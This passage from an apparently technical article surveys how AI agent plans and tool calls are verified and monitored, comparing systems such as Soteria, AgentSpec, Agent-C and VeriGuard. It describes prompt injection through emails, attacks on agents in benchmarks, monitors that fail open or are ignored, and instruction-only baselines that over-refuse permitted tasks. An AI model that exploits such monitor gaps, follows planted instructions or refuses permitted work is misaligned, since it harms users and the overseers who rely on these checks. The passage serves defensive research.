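He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and other software. They used four models and compared Soteria with four alternatives. In the simplest, the model only had the policy in its instructions. In NeMo Guardrails, the model also judged each proposed call before it ran. AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check rules at runtime but do not verify a plan. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking any of the formal conditions. The table gives the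 success rate of the best alternative in each case, followed by Soteria's:

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% → 60% | 20% → 35% | 2% → 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% → 62% | 39% → 46% | 2% → 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 32% → 56% | 5% → 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% → 88% | 47% → 90% | 12% → 19% |

Across all models and tasks, the agents committed no violations with Soteria, 305 with no guardrail, and between 212 and 249 with each of the other alternatives.

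This last result shows less than it seems to, because the evaluation counts violations of the same formulas that the monitor enforces. The 98 formulas took a few hours per benchmark to write. While auditing the results, He and colleagues corrected some formulas that misstated the policy and added others that were missing. The published versions still have gaps. The airline pays compensation of 100 dollars per passenger for a cancelled flight and 50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount in both cases. If an agent paid 100 dollars per passenger for a delay, it would break the policy, but the evaluation would not count a violation.

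The success rates also favour Soteria because they don't count tasks completed with a violation. If violations are ignored, both Claude models completed fewer Toolathlon tasks with Soteria than with no guardrail. Opus's rate fell from 30% to 19% and Haiku's from 16% to 9%. Chance may also have affected the table, which reports a single run. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three attempts at repair instead of eight. Soteria's average success rate was then 50.8% and AgentSpec's 48.0%, a difference too small to be conclusive. AgentSpec averaged 4.4 violations per run and Soteria had none.

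Much of the gain in other cases comes from simply having a plan. In one retail task, Opus without a guardrail looked up everything it needed for an exchange, then transferred the customer to a human. Across the retail tasks that required a change, it made the change in only 57% without a guardrail, but in all of them when it had a plan that named the call to make.

He and colleagues separated the contributions by adding one component at a time on the airline tasks:

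| Components | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| + verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| + reusable sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| + monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Static verification removed only three violations for each model. Some plans had not passed every check, but the larger problem is probably that a proof about a plan does not cover a run that departs from it. With reusable sub-plans, 65 of GPT-5.4-mini's 68 plans passed every check, but its agent still committed 12 violations without the monitor and none with it. Gemini completed 62% of tasks both with and without the monitor, but without it, more than a third of the completed tasks involved a violation.

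The executing agent's freedom is a design choice in Soteria. In Meijer's version and in SPA, an ordinary program runs the plan step by step and cannot add or skip anything. A proof about the plan then applies to the run, as long as the tools meet their contracts.

Soteria makes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, which raises its cost. An airline task with Opus cost 80 cents on average, compared with 32 cents without a guardrail. With GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria raised the cost about fourfold, to 12.5 cents. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and on these Soteria was cheaper than the unguarded agent for all four models because the agent wasted fewer steps. The median planning time was between 0.4 and 2.7 seconds per turn, depending on the model.

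### Lean4Agent and RefineAct

Two other systems let a language model write the conditions, with no person checking each one. They differ from Soteria in what they can express and in what they leave to trust:

| | Soteria | Lean4Agent | RefineAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the conditions | Formulas about calls, arguments and results | Lean predicates, which developers can extend | Labels for facts, and text patterns for risky commands |
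| Who writes them | A model, then people check them | A model | A model, anew for each request |
| Time of the checks | Before the run and at each call | Before and after the run | At each call |
| Main assumption | Tools meet their contracts | Each model step can meet its postcondition | The derived plan captures the request |

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) represents a plan as a workflow whose steps are mostly instructions to a language model, such as "find the cause of the bug". Each step has a precondition and a postcondition, and Lean checks that every precondition follows from what earlier steps should have established. Lean can express conditions that an SMT solver can't handle, but some predicates have only a plain-language explanation, which Lean can't evaluate.

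Lean4Agent uses Lean to prove that a workflow is consistent before it runs. The proof assumes that a model given a suitable starting point can produce a result that meets the step's postcondition. For a postcondition such as "the bug is fixed", that assumes most of what the user wants to know. In one faulty workflow, Lean detected before the run that a step was supposed to verify a repair using evidence from an earlier step, but the system ran each step without access to the earlier conversation. After a run, Lean4Agent tests the assumption on the recorded results, using Lean, ordinary programs or a language model as judge, and identifies the step that failed.

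To measure the value of the check, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows and picked three that passed and three that failed. Five other models then used them. On 50 hard programming problems, the models solved 58% with the workflows that passed and 43% with those that failed. On 100 questions about AI research papers, the rates were 37% and 28%. With only three workflows in each group, part of the difference may come from which ones they picked. The experiment measured task success, not safety, so it supports using the check to find badly organized workflows.

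Batole, Khomh and Rajan (2026), in *RefineAct*, automate more of the process. A language model turns the user's request into a plan of steps with preconditions and postconditions, written in the logic language Prolog. The agent doesn't have to follow the plan from the start, but a verifier compares each action it proposes with the plan. For the request "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000", the plan is:

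    1. check_balance
         precondition:   true
         postcondition:  balance_known
    2. transfer_money (500 dollars to Alice)
         precondition:   balance_known
         postcondition:  transfer_complete

If the agent tries to transfer the money first, the verifier blocks the call and returns a message to check the balance. But neither condition compares the balance with $1,000, so the transfer's precondition is true as soon as the agent has looked up the balance, even if the account holds only $600. The only remaining protection is that the plan also includes a step asking the user to confirm the transfer. The model put the steps in the right order but wrote a precondition that is too weak, and nobody reviewed it.

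Batole and colleagues tested RefineAct on 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates the tools. With RefineAct's checks, the share of tasks with a safety failure fell from 77% to 39%, and the average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. The verifier sent back 27% of the 1,081 proposed actions for revision, usually because a necessary earlier step was missing. The agent corrected 68% of these within three attempts. If the agent fails three times, however, RefineAct lets it go ahead with the last action it proposed. RefineAct can therefore give the agent useful advice, but it can't guarantee that the agent's actions meet even the conditions RefineAct derived.

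### Tasks that nobody can plan in full

The main objection to verifying a plan is that many tasks cannot be fully planned in advance. An agent looking for a bug chooses its second test after seeing the result of the first. An agent handling a customer's complaint may not yet know what the complaint is.

A plan can branch to handle several outcomes, and it can leave a judgement, but not the whole procedure, to a language model. In one of Soteria's plans, a model selects flights. The step's postcondition is that the model returns at least one flight and that every flight has enough seats for all passengers. The verifier uses this condition in the proof, and Soteria checks it when the model answers. If repeated attempts fail, the run stops. The planning model still has to foresee the kinds of result that may occur, and each kind makes the plan longer. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM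 Agents* (2026), model checking, which explores all of a system's possible states, becomes intractable as plans grow longer and use a larger vocabulary.

CaMeLoT, which uses this method, keeps the problem small by ignoring the conditions on branches and loops. Its verifier assumes that the plan could take any branch and repeat a loop any number of times. This covers every real run but also runs that could never happen, so the verifier may reject a safe plan. CaMeLoT also treats tools as black boxes, without preconditions or postconditions. It can therefore verify that a check comes before a cancellation, but it cannot verify that the plan cancels only if the check succeeded, as Soteria does. Soteria simplifies the problem differently, by rejecting plans with cycles, although a plan can still apply the same action to each item on a list.

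Reusable sub-plans make branching more manageable. An airline can give its cancellation and refund procedures their own contracts and verify each procedure once. The planning model then only has to combine them, and the verifier treats each one like a tool. In the airline tests with GPT-5.4-mini, sub-plans reduced the median plan from 11 states to 8, and the share of plans that passed every check rose from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68. Sub-plans work for procedures that a company has already standardized, but somebody has to prepare the library of sub-plans, and it offers little help with an unusual request.

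For more open-ended tasks, the agent can plan as far as it is able, act, and then plan again. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls rechecking the whole plan after every change a strong baseline, and proposes checking only the affected parts when that is useful. Its example is a coding agent fixing a bug. The agent may read the code, edit a test and run programs in an isolated environment, but may not deploy anything or change credentials. It can invent new ways to fix the bug as it works, but the limits on its effects stay the same.

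Replanning weakens one of the protections in Meijer's email example. The model that writes the second plan may have read the results of the first, including any instructions an attacker put in an email. Those instructions can lead the model to add a call, and the verifier will stop that call only if it breaks a stated rule.

In Girrens and Wang's SPA, the planning model writes one plan per request and never receives the tools' output. SPA also withholds the verifier's error messages from the model, so that it can't keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes. CaMeLoT and Soteria return such messages to help the model repair the plan. This does no harm if the conditions are right, because any plan that passes meets them. If the conditions are too weak, each further attempt gives the model another chance to produce an unsafe plan that passes.

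Girrens and Wang ran SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions. They tried one type of attack, and no attempt succeeded when SPA's data-flow check was on. But the check reduced the share of tasks that the agent could complete from 53% to 29%. The agent planned only once whether or not the check was on, so the loss comes from the strict rule about data, not the ban on replanning. SPA rejects plans that use untrusted data for sensitive actions, and many legitimate tasks require this, such as paying a genuine invoice using the account number printed on it.

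Ciliberto and colleagues require a proof with each call instead of a complete plan. In their main example, a travel agency's AI agent has to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa for a family for at most 2,000 euros. Before it books a hotel for 900 euros, it must prove that the total, including possible fees, will stay within the budget. It can then read the result and decide what to do next without having planned the rest of the trip.

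The drawback is that the check doesn't account for later steps. If the agent books a second night for another 900 euros, the proof is still correct, because the total of 1,800 is within the 2,000 euro limit. But only 200 euros remain for the third night, and there may be no suitable hotel at that price. The check keeps the family's spending within the agreed limit but doesn't guarantee them a complete trip.

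## Checking conditions while the agent acts

An agent that picks one call at a time makes no plan that could be verified in advance, so a monitor has to test each call just before it runs. By then the arguments are fixed and the shop's records supply the other values, so testing a precondition usually takes a lookup and a comparison rather than a proof. Most of the difficulty is in the timing, because the records can change between the test and the call, and the monitor can't test a postcondition until the tool has acted.

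### One monitored call

Suppose a customer paid 120 dollars for order 17, the shop has refunded 30, and an agent asks to refund another 60. A monitor that enforces the contract of refund goes through six steps:

1. It intercepts the request refund(17, 60) before the tool receives it.
2. It reads the order's record, finds 120 dollars paid and 30 refunded, and keeps a copy of these values.
3. It tests the precondition. As 60 is positive and no more than 90, the call may go ahead. If the agent had asked for 100, the monitor would have blocked the call and told the model why.
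4. It runs the tool.
5. It reads the record again and tests the postcondition. The refunded sum should now be 90, the old value plus 60, and the sum paid should still be 120.
6. It adds the call and its result to the trace and passes the result to the model.

The frame condition in step 5 is awkward to check. To confirm that no other order changed, the monitor would have to compare the whole table before and after the action, and other agents may have made legitimate changes in the meantime. Checking only the order concerned is more practical, with a proof about the tool or database permissions covering the rest.

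*ToolGate* automates a similar cycle for agents that choose among thousands of tools. The software keeps a record of facts that earlier calls established. When the model requests a tool, a search produces a ranked list of candidates, and the software skips those whose preconditions are false. It then generates the arguments for the next candidate and runs it. If the result meets the tool's postcondition, the software adds it to the record. If not, it discards the result and tries the next candidate. In one example, a weather service returns the temperature in New York but not the humidity that its postcondition requires, so the software calls another service.

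On MCP-Universe, a benchmark of tasks with real online services, ToolGate rejected 17.6% of calls for an unmet precondition and 11.8% for an unmet postcondition. The most common fault after a call, at 6.3%, was a tool that reported success but returned nothing. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the agent completed 57% of tasks on average. The rate fell to 52.5% without precondition checks and to 46.2% without postcondition checks.

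The same procedure would be dangerous for refunds. If a refund tool pays out 60 dollars but returns an incomplete receipt, discarding the receipt does not bring the money back, and the next candidate would pay the customer again. The steps are also in the wrong order for refunds, because ToolGate's published algorithm tests the precondition before it generates the arguments, so the precondition cannot check the amount. This order seems to conflict with the paper's own analysis, according to which the precondition test catches invented arguments, such as identifiers of nonexistent files.

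### Three monitors compared

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for rules about an agent's actions. In this language, a shop could require a person to inspect large refunds:

    rule @large_refund
    trigger refund
    check   amount_over_100
    enforce user_inspection
    end

The "check" line describes when the monitor must step in, so it is the negation of a precondition. A developer or a language model writes each check as a Python function. Apart from asking a person, a rule can stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the model reconsider.

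Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a coding agent that received 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. A person then judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. Of the unflagged programs, 58 did not contain the flaw that the instruction had asked for. If these unflagged programs without the flaw are excluded, the rules flagged 91% of the rest. However, the rules came from descriptions of the same risks that the test covered, so the rate for unfamiliar risks may be lower. In a simulated household, similar rules stopped a robot from carrying out any of the hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, and reduced its success on safe tasks only from 59% to 54%.

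Agent-C, built by Kamath and colleagues, acts earlier, while the model is still producing the call. Its rules can require one call before or after another and can refer to arguments, earlier results and data held by the tools. For each proposed call, Agent-C combines the trace, the call and the rules into one formula. An SMT solver then determines whether any continuation of the run could satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open-weight models, whose internal probabilities are accessible, it can go back to the start of the function name and make the rejected choice less likely. With commercial models, it has to send the whole prompt again. After a set number of failures, it substitutes a call that only records an error.

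Kamath and colleagues compared the two systems on customer-service tasks, using three open-weight models. On average, the agents followed the policy in 38% of runs without a guardrail, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C's result is expected, because it releases a call only after the solver has accepted it. Kamath and colleagues argue that AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to the tools' data. A developer could probably write a Python check that queries the database, so part of the gap may reflect how Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules. Enforcement did not make the agents less useful. In the conference version of the paper, the share of tasks completed within the policy rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5.

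ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues, divides each contract into an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent. For instance, a contract may assume that the company's policy service supplies valid authorizations and guarantee that the agent refunds only within the authorized limit. If a refund goes wrong, the monitor can report which of the two failed, much as Meyer's contracts assign a bug to the caller or the function. The rules can require something to happen always, eventually, next, or until something else happens. ContrAgent updates each rule after every event and keeps only what remains to be satisfied, so a check takes no longer at the end of a long run than at the start.

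On a benchmark of customer-service procedures, Gemini 2.5 Flash without the rules completed 91% of the permitted tasks but handled only 32% of the forbidden ones correctly. Adding the procedure to its instructions raised correct handling of forbidden tasks to 94%, but the model then refused so often that it completed only 64% of the permitted ones. With ContrAgent, it completed 90% of the permitted tasks and handled 98% of the forbidden ones correctly. The monitor added a median of 0.135 seconds per task, compared with 1.34 seconds for a second language model that judged each call. The benchmark supplies its procedures in a structured form, so Xiao and colleagues avoided most of the work of interpreting a policy.

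| | AgentSpec | Agent-C | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rule can refer to | The request, the run so far and the proposed action, through Python functions | Order of calls, arguments, earlier results and the tools' data | Order of calls, arguments, results, permissions and running totals |
| When it acts | Before an action, after its result and at the end of the task | While the model generates a call, and at the end | Before a call, when the result arrives and at the end |
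| What it does | Asks a person, has the model reconsider, runs a fixed action or stops | Makes the model generate a different call | Blocks the call, redirects it or asks a person |

### What stopping a run can enforce

In 2000, Fred Schneider considered a monitor that follows a run step by step and stops it if the next step would break the rule. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. Xiao and colleagues adapt this kind of monitor to tool calls.

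The monitor has to decide from the run so far whether to stop the agent. It may stop a run only if no continuation would be acceptable, because otherwise it would reject runs that follow the rule. By definition, every run that breaks a safety property reaches a point where no continuation is acceptable, while no run reaches such a point for a liveness property. For example, an agent that has to send a customer a confirmation may still send it after an hour of inactivity, and stopping the agent would ensure that the confirmation is never sent.

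A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties, because it must be able to both detect the forbidden step and prevent it. A shop can block its own refund call, but it cannot stop a bank from crediting the wrong account afterwards.

A monitor that can act, rather than only stop the agent, could send the missing confirmation email itself, using something like AgentSpec's fixed actions. It still could not guarantee that the email arrives. Some agents need a monitor that can act because stopping is dangerous for them. In one of AgentSpec's driving tests, a car broke a traffic law by stopping in the fast lane behind an obstacle. AgentSpec's rule against collisions therefore changes the distances the car keeps when it follows, yields or overtakes.

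### When a condition turns out to be false

A monitor checks preconditions before a tool runs, so it can block a call that fails the check before the call does any harm. By the time a postcondition fails, the tool has already acted, and Xiao and colleagues note that withholding its result from the agent does not undo its effects. This hardly matters for a tool that only reads data, and withholding the result can even prevent harm, for example when a web page contains an attacker's instructions. For a tool that pays money or sends email, a postcondition check can only raise an alarm.

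A database transaction solves this problem for the shop's own records. The database makes the changes provisionally, the monitor tests the postcondition, and the database then makes the changes final or cancels them. For example, the faulty refund function from the beginning overwrites the refunded sum when it pays out the rest of an order. For a final refund of 90 dollars on order 17, it would record a total of 90 dollars refunded instead of the 120 the contract requires. Inside a transaction, the monitor finds the error before the change is final, and the database cancels it.

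Cancelling a transaction in the shop's database cannot recall a bank transfer, so the refund function should only write a payment instruction into the database. A separate program should send the money once the transaction is final. If another company runs the tool, the shop usually cannot include the tool's changes in a transaction.

In a dry run, the tool reports what it would do without doing it. Before deleting "*.txt", the agent could list the matching files, and the monitor would find notes.txt among them. This lets the monitor test a postcondition in advance. But many services have no dry-run mode, and the forecast may be wrong if the data changes before the real run.

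Compensation is a second action that offsets the first, such as restoring a deleted file from a backup. This isn't always possible. The file may have no recent backup. To recover a mistaken refund, the shop has to charge the customer again, and the customer may object or have closed the account. If the agent has emailed confidential data to a stranger, no later action can undo the disclosure.

The remaining remedy is to have a person approve the call before the agent makes it. This suits rare and irreversible actions, for which the other remedies are weakest. It is too slow for a car that has to brake, and a person who reviews a thousand refunds a day may start approving them without reading.

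Blocking a call also leaves open what the agent should do next. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, compared several responses on a benchmark of attacks on agents, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response to a forbidden action | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
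| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Explain the violation and block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

An agent that receives only an explanation can still carry out the attack, and sometimes does. Adding an explanation to a block raises the completion rate because the agent learns which rule it broke and can look for a permitted way to finish the task.

### The gap between check and use

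Two agents now work on order 17, perhaps because the customer has written both by email and by chat. The order still has 90 dollars left to refund, and each agent asks for 60:

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Total refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor checks 60 ≤ 90: passes | | 30 |
| 2 | | Monitor checks 60 ≤ 90: passes | 30 |
| 3 | Refund of 60 runs | | 90 |
| 4 | | Refund of 60 runs | 150 |

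Both monitors tested the right condition on correct data, but the shop still refunded 150 dollars on a 120-dollar order. The earlier proof that refunds never exceed the sum paid does not apply here, because it depends on each precondition still holding when its call starts. Agent-C has the same limitation, since Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data.

The postcondition may not reveal the error either. Suppose each call of the refund tool reads the old sum of 30, adds 60 and writes 90 into the record. The final entry is then 90, which passes both monitors' checks, although the shop has paid out 150 in all. Only a check that also counts the payments would detect the error.

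The solution is to make the test and the change a single step that nothing can interrupt, which programmers call atomic. In SQL, the usual language for databases, it looks like this:

    UPDATE orders
    SET    refunded = refunded + 60
    WHERE  id = 17 AND refunded + 60 <= paid

The last line contains the precondition, and the line above it contains the effect. The database handles the two requests one after the other. Agent A's request changes the refunded sum from 30 to 90. For agent B's request, the condition is false because 90 + 60 exceeds 120, so the database changes nothing. The tool sends money only if the database reports a changed row, so the total refunded stays at 90.

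If the bank then declines the payment, the tool has to subtract the 60 dollars from the record. Until it does, the record shows more refunded than the customer has received, which may delay a legitimate refund but cannot cause an excessive one.

The atomic step has to be part of the tool or the database, because a monitor that only examines calls from outside the tool cannot prevent changes between its check and the tool's action. A monitor could instead lock the order before the check and unlock it after the call. This works only if every program that issues refunds uses the same lock, including the one the shop's staff use.

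A shared daily budget of 500 dollars fails if each agent's monitor keeps its own total, because two agents can then spend 1,000 dollars. Waiting for a person's approval widens the gap between checking a precondition and acting from milliseconds to minutes or hours, so the monitor should check the precondition again after the person approves.

### Timeouts, partial success and stale data

A contract that allows a tool to return either "done" or "failed" omits a common case, in which no answer arrives. Suppose an agent requests a 40-dollar refund on order 17 and the connection breaks. The request may never have reached the shop, or the shop may have paid the refund and only the reply was lost. Without the reply, the monitor cannot determine whether the postcondition holds.

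If the agent tries again, the precondition blocks a duplicate refund only when the remaining balance happens to be too small. If the first request had been for 60 dollars and had succeeded, only 30 would be left, and the monitor would block the second. But a successful refund of 40 dollars leaves 50, so the monitor allows a second refund of 40 and the customer receives 80 dollars.

Many payment services prevent duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result without paying again. The corresponding postcondition in the contract is that the list of payments contains at most one payment with that key. The program around the model should create the key once for each intended refund. If the model made up a new key for every attempt, the service would treat a retry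 as a separate refund.

For a tool without such keys, the contract needs a third outcome, "unknown". The monitor can then use an ordinary precondition on the trace to block further refunds on the order until a lookup establishes what happened.

Partial success causes a similar problem for functions that do several things. Suppose refund_lines has to refund two items for 50 and 40 dollars, and the bank accepts the first but declines the second. The refunded sum has risen from 30 to 80 dollars instead of the intended 120. This result violates a contract that allows only complete success or no change. It satisfies a looser contract that allows any sum up to 120, but the agent couldn't use that contract to decide what to do next. The function should therefore return a list of the completed items, with a postcondition that this list matches the payments, so that a retry can leave those items out.

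A check can wrongly pass because of stale data even if there is only one agent. Large databases often keep copies that lag behind the original by a few seconds. If the monitor reads from such a copy, an agent can refund 60 dollars twice in quick succession, because the copy still shows 90 dollars left at the second check. ToolGate's record of established facts can also be out of date, because it contains only what the agent's own calls returned, so a refund by a staff member would not appear in it.

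Old data can also make a correct call look wrong. After a successful refund, a lagging copy still shows 30 dollars refunded where the postcondition requires 90. If the monitor treats this as a failure and tries again, it causes the double payment it was supposed to prevent. A version number on each record helps. The monitor saves the version it read, and the database accepts a change only if the record still has that version.

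### How often agent software makes the necessary checks

Weng and colleagues found that few of the model calls in 40 open-source agent systems meet their full contract. They also measured how the programs enforce their rules. A postcondition on a model's reply is often also a precondition for a tool, because the reply names the tool and its arguments, and the program has to check them before the tool runs.

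They distinguished three levels of assurance. At the weakest level, the program instructs the model to follow a rule but never checks whether it does. At the middle level, code checks for violations and rejects or repairs them. At the strongest level, the model lacks the capability to violate the rule. If the rule is that refunds go back to the original payment method, the shop could write it into the model's instructions, compare the method in each call with the one on the order, or offer only refund(order, amount), which doesn't let the model choose a method.

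Of the 5,017 rules in the systems, about 22% were only requests to the model, 70% were checked in code, and 8% relied on a missing capability. At least 268 of the requests were simple enough for code to check, such as a limit on the length of a list.

The results are worse when measured against the rules that the systems needed. Weng and colleagues identified 2,699 of these rules and found that 63% were not fully met. Most of the failures were incomplete checks, such as a test on one path through the program but not on another. The systems had no corresponding check for 15% of the needed rules. Among postconditions, 72% were not fully met. Where a rule required removing a capability, only a quarter of the systems' implementations did so.

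Many of these failures have little effect on security. Weng and colleagues found that 290 of the 1,697 gaps were exploitable, and that the missing rule would have blocked or narrowed the attack in 114 cases. They traced these to 60 separate weaknesses and triggered 38. A small change to the code stopped the original attack in all 38 cases but completely closed only 23 of the weaknesses.

A check can also exist but have no effect. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional safety check in which a model decides whether to allow a tool call. If the request fails, or the model's reply is empty or unreadable, the program allows the call. In Skyvern, an agent that operates web browsers, one component correctly refuses certain clicks, but the code that performs clicks never reads its decision. A monitor should block a call whenever it cannot complete its check, and the agent should be able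 to reach the tool only through the monitor.

Deployed products enforce some conditions. Weng and colleagues found that 32 of the 40 systems restricted which tools or models could be used, and 27 had checks that approve an output before it is used. The coding agent Cline, for instance, asks the user to approve tool calls. Microsoft says that enforcement in practice is scattered across prompts, application code, content classifiers and other components. It has published the Agent Control Specification, an open format with software for enforcing policies while agents run. A common format can specify where the checks take place, but each company still has to write the conditions for its own tools.

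### Proving the monitor itself

A monitor is ordinary software, so a verifier can check it in a way that it cannot check the language model. The proof treats the model as a source of arbitrary requests. For refunds, the central part of the monitor might be:

    request := anything the model may send
    if request = refund(order, amount)
       and 0 < amount ≤ paid(order) − refunded(order)
    then run request
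    else reject it

The verifier has to show that the precondition of refund holds whenever the second-to-last line runs the tool. This follows directly from the test in the lines above, whatever the request was.

Miculicich and colleagues verify monitors that an AI system writes. In VeriGuard, a language model turns a request such as "the agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses" into a Python function that allows or denies an action. It also writes the function's preconditions and postconditions. The system asks the user about ambiguities, runs tests, and passes the function to Nagini, a verifier for Python. If the proof fails, the model uses the error message to revise the function or its conditions.

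The proof covers only the function's decision, not the data it receives. While the agent runs, another language model extracts the function's arguments from the agent's text. If an email has one internal and one outside recipient and this model misses the outside address, the verified function receives only the internal address and correctly allows the email. Miculicich and colleagues chose to extract arguments with a language model because an agent's data may be unstructured. Where a tool call already lists its arguments separately, the monitor can read them directly and avoid this problem.

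With VeriGuard, no attack succeeded on the benchmark for any of four models. But the attack success rate was already zero before the proof step was added, and it was also zero when a language model judged the actions without any verified code. The benchmark provides no evidence that the proof stopped additional attacks, though a proof could still matter for rare inputs that the benchmark does not contain. VeriGuard's measured advantage was in task completion. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 63% of tasks under VeriGuard, compared with 40% under the language model judge.

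In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified the software between the model and its tools. They chose PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents, and proved in Dafny that the agent can read only files inside a given folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. In the proof, the model is a function without a body, so Dafny has to consider every action the interface can represent.

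The proof relates two descriptions of the framework, an abstract account of the permitted effects and a detailed model of the loop that carries out actions. Dafny proved that every step of the detailed model matches a permitted step of the abstract one. AI agents wrote both descriptions and the proof. Dafny took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to check each path through the workflow, and its compiler then translated the verified program into Python.

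The guarantee applies only if the agent has no other way to affect the outside world. It also depends on how narrow the interface is. If an approved tool runs arbitrary commands, the list of approved tools provides little protection. An approved refund tool could pay out any amount, because the three conditions do not limit it. A stricter policy could set a limit, since the method allows conditions on arguments and the system's state. But Moon and Varshney leave concurrency out of their model, so a shop with two agents would still need the atomic update in its database to prevent the refund of 150 dollars.

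## When the conditions themselves are wrong

A proof shows that code meets its contract. If the contract is wrong, code with a valid proof can still do harm, as with the plan that deleted every text file because its postcondition covered only two of them. A prover cannot find such an error by itself because it works only from the code and the contract, and either may differ from what the user wanted.

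### Correct proofs of wrong contracts

The earlier contract for finding the largest number in a list is small enough to show each kind of error:

    largest(list)
      precondition:   list is not empty
      postcondition:  result ∈ list
                      for every x in list:  x ≤ result

Each row of the table changes one part of this contract:

| Error | Faulty version | What a verifier then does |
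|---|---|---|
| Missing postcondition | none | Accepts any body that terminates without crashing |
| Trivial postcondition | result = result | The same |
| Postcondition too weak | for every x in list: x ≤ result | Accepts a body that returns the largest number plus one |
| Postcondition too strong | result is greater than every other entry | Rejects a correct body, because of lists such as [7, 7, 3] |
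| Precondition too weak | any list | Rejects every body, because an empty list has no largest number |
| Precondition too strong | list has exactly one entry | Accepts a body that always returns the first entry |
| Contradictory preconditions | list is not empty, and every entry is smaller than the first | Accepts any body, with any postcondition |

A postcondition can be both too weak and too strong. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "result ≥ 0" for a function that returns the largest number in a list. A function body that always returns 0 meets this condition, so a verifier accepts 0 as the largest number in [5, 3, 7]. If the list may contain negative numbers, the same condition rejects −3, the right answer for [−5, −3].

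The contradiction in the last row is easy to write by accident. "Every entry" includes the first one, which is not smaller than itself, so no list meets the precondition. A condition that is never true implies every other condition, so the proof succeeds even with the postcondition "result = 1 and result = 2". If other verified code calls the function, verifying that code exposes the error, because no caller can prove the precondition. If the only caller is an agent and nothing checks its calls, the error can stay hidden. A simple safeguard is to look for at least one input that satisfies all the preconditions.

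People usually notice when a postcondition is too strong, because correct code fails to verify. One that is too weak is easier to miss, because the proof still succeeds. A precondition that is too strong can let faulty code verify, because the author of a function's body may assume that the precondition holds. But the precondition of a tool such as `refund` also limits what the agent may do, so one that is too weak is dangerous too. If it required only that the amount be positive, the body of `refund` would still verify, and the agent could refund $1,000 on a $120 order.

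Researchers often call contracts "sound" or "complete", but they disagree on what the words mean, so "too weak" and "too strong" are less confusing. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls a specification sound if it accepts all correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, use the two words the other way round. A postcondition that accepts 100 as the largest number in [5, 3, 7] is incomplete by Lahiri's definition and unsound by the definition in *Verus-SpecGym*. Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, call a precondition unsound if it is too weak, but a postcondition unsound if it is too strong.

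### A 99% verification rate with few postconditions

Vempaty and colleagues measured how little the label "verified" can mean. They reproduced a 2025 pipeline in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they generated ten solutions for each of the 164 small problems in HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the solutions. They then examined the postconditions of the accepted ones:

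| Postcondition | Share of accepted solutions |
|---|---|
| None | 94.7% |
| One that uses no named condition from the specification | 3.4% |
| One that uses a named condition from the specification | 1.9% |

On two other benchmarks, the last figure was 2.7% and 2.3%.

Dafny had still proved some properties of the solutions without postconditions, such as termination, but a function that returns 0 for every list also terminates. The expected results appeared only in test cases, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks when the program runs.

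Vempaty and colleagues criticize the use of the acceptance rate as a measure of quality. They do not blame the pipeline for this result, because its prompt did not request postconditions. The example in the prompt shows a function without one, and the model followed it. The researchers also acknowledge that their check is only syntactic. It looks for a name from the specification in the postcondition, so it would reject the correct two-line postcondition of largest, which uses no such name, and accept a named condition that is always true. The share of solutions with a meaningful postcondition may therefore be higher than 1.9%, but it cannot exceed 5.3%, the share with any postcondition.

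Even so, 92.6% of the solutions passed HumanEval's original tests and 77.4% passed a more demanding set. A reader could not have inferred from the verification rate that more than a fifth would fail the harder tests.

The team's own pipeline is stricter and rejects any component whose postcondition does not use a named condition from the specification. One AI agent writes the specification in Dafny, another writes the code, and a third works on the proof. On two benchmarks with Rust as the target language, some fully verified solutions still failed hidden tests: 124 of 1,080 on one (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 on the other (14.8%). Such a failure could come from a weak contract or, as Vempaty and colleagues point out, from a faulty translation from Dafny to Rust or an error in the tests. They did not determine how many failures had each cause.

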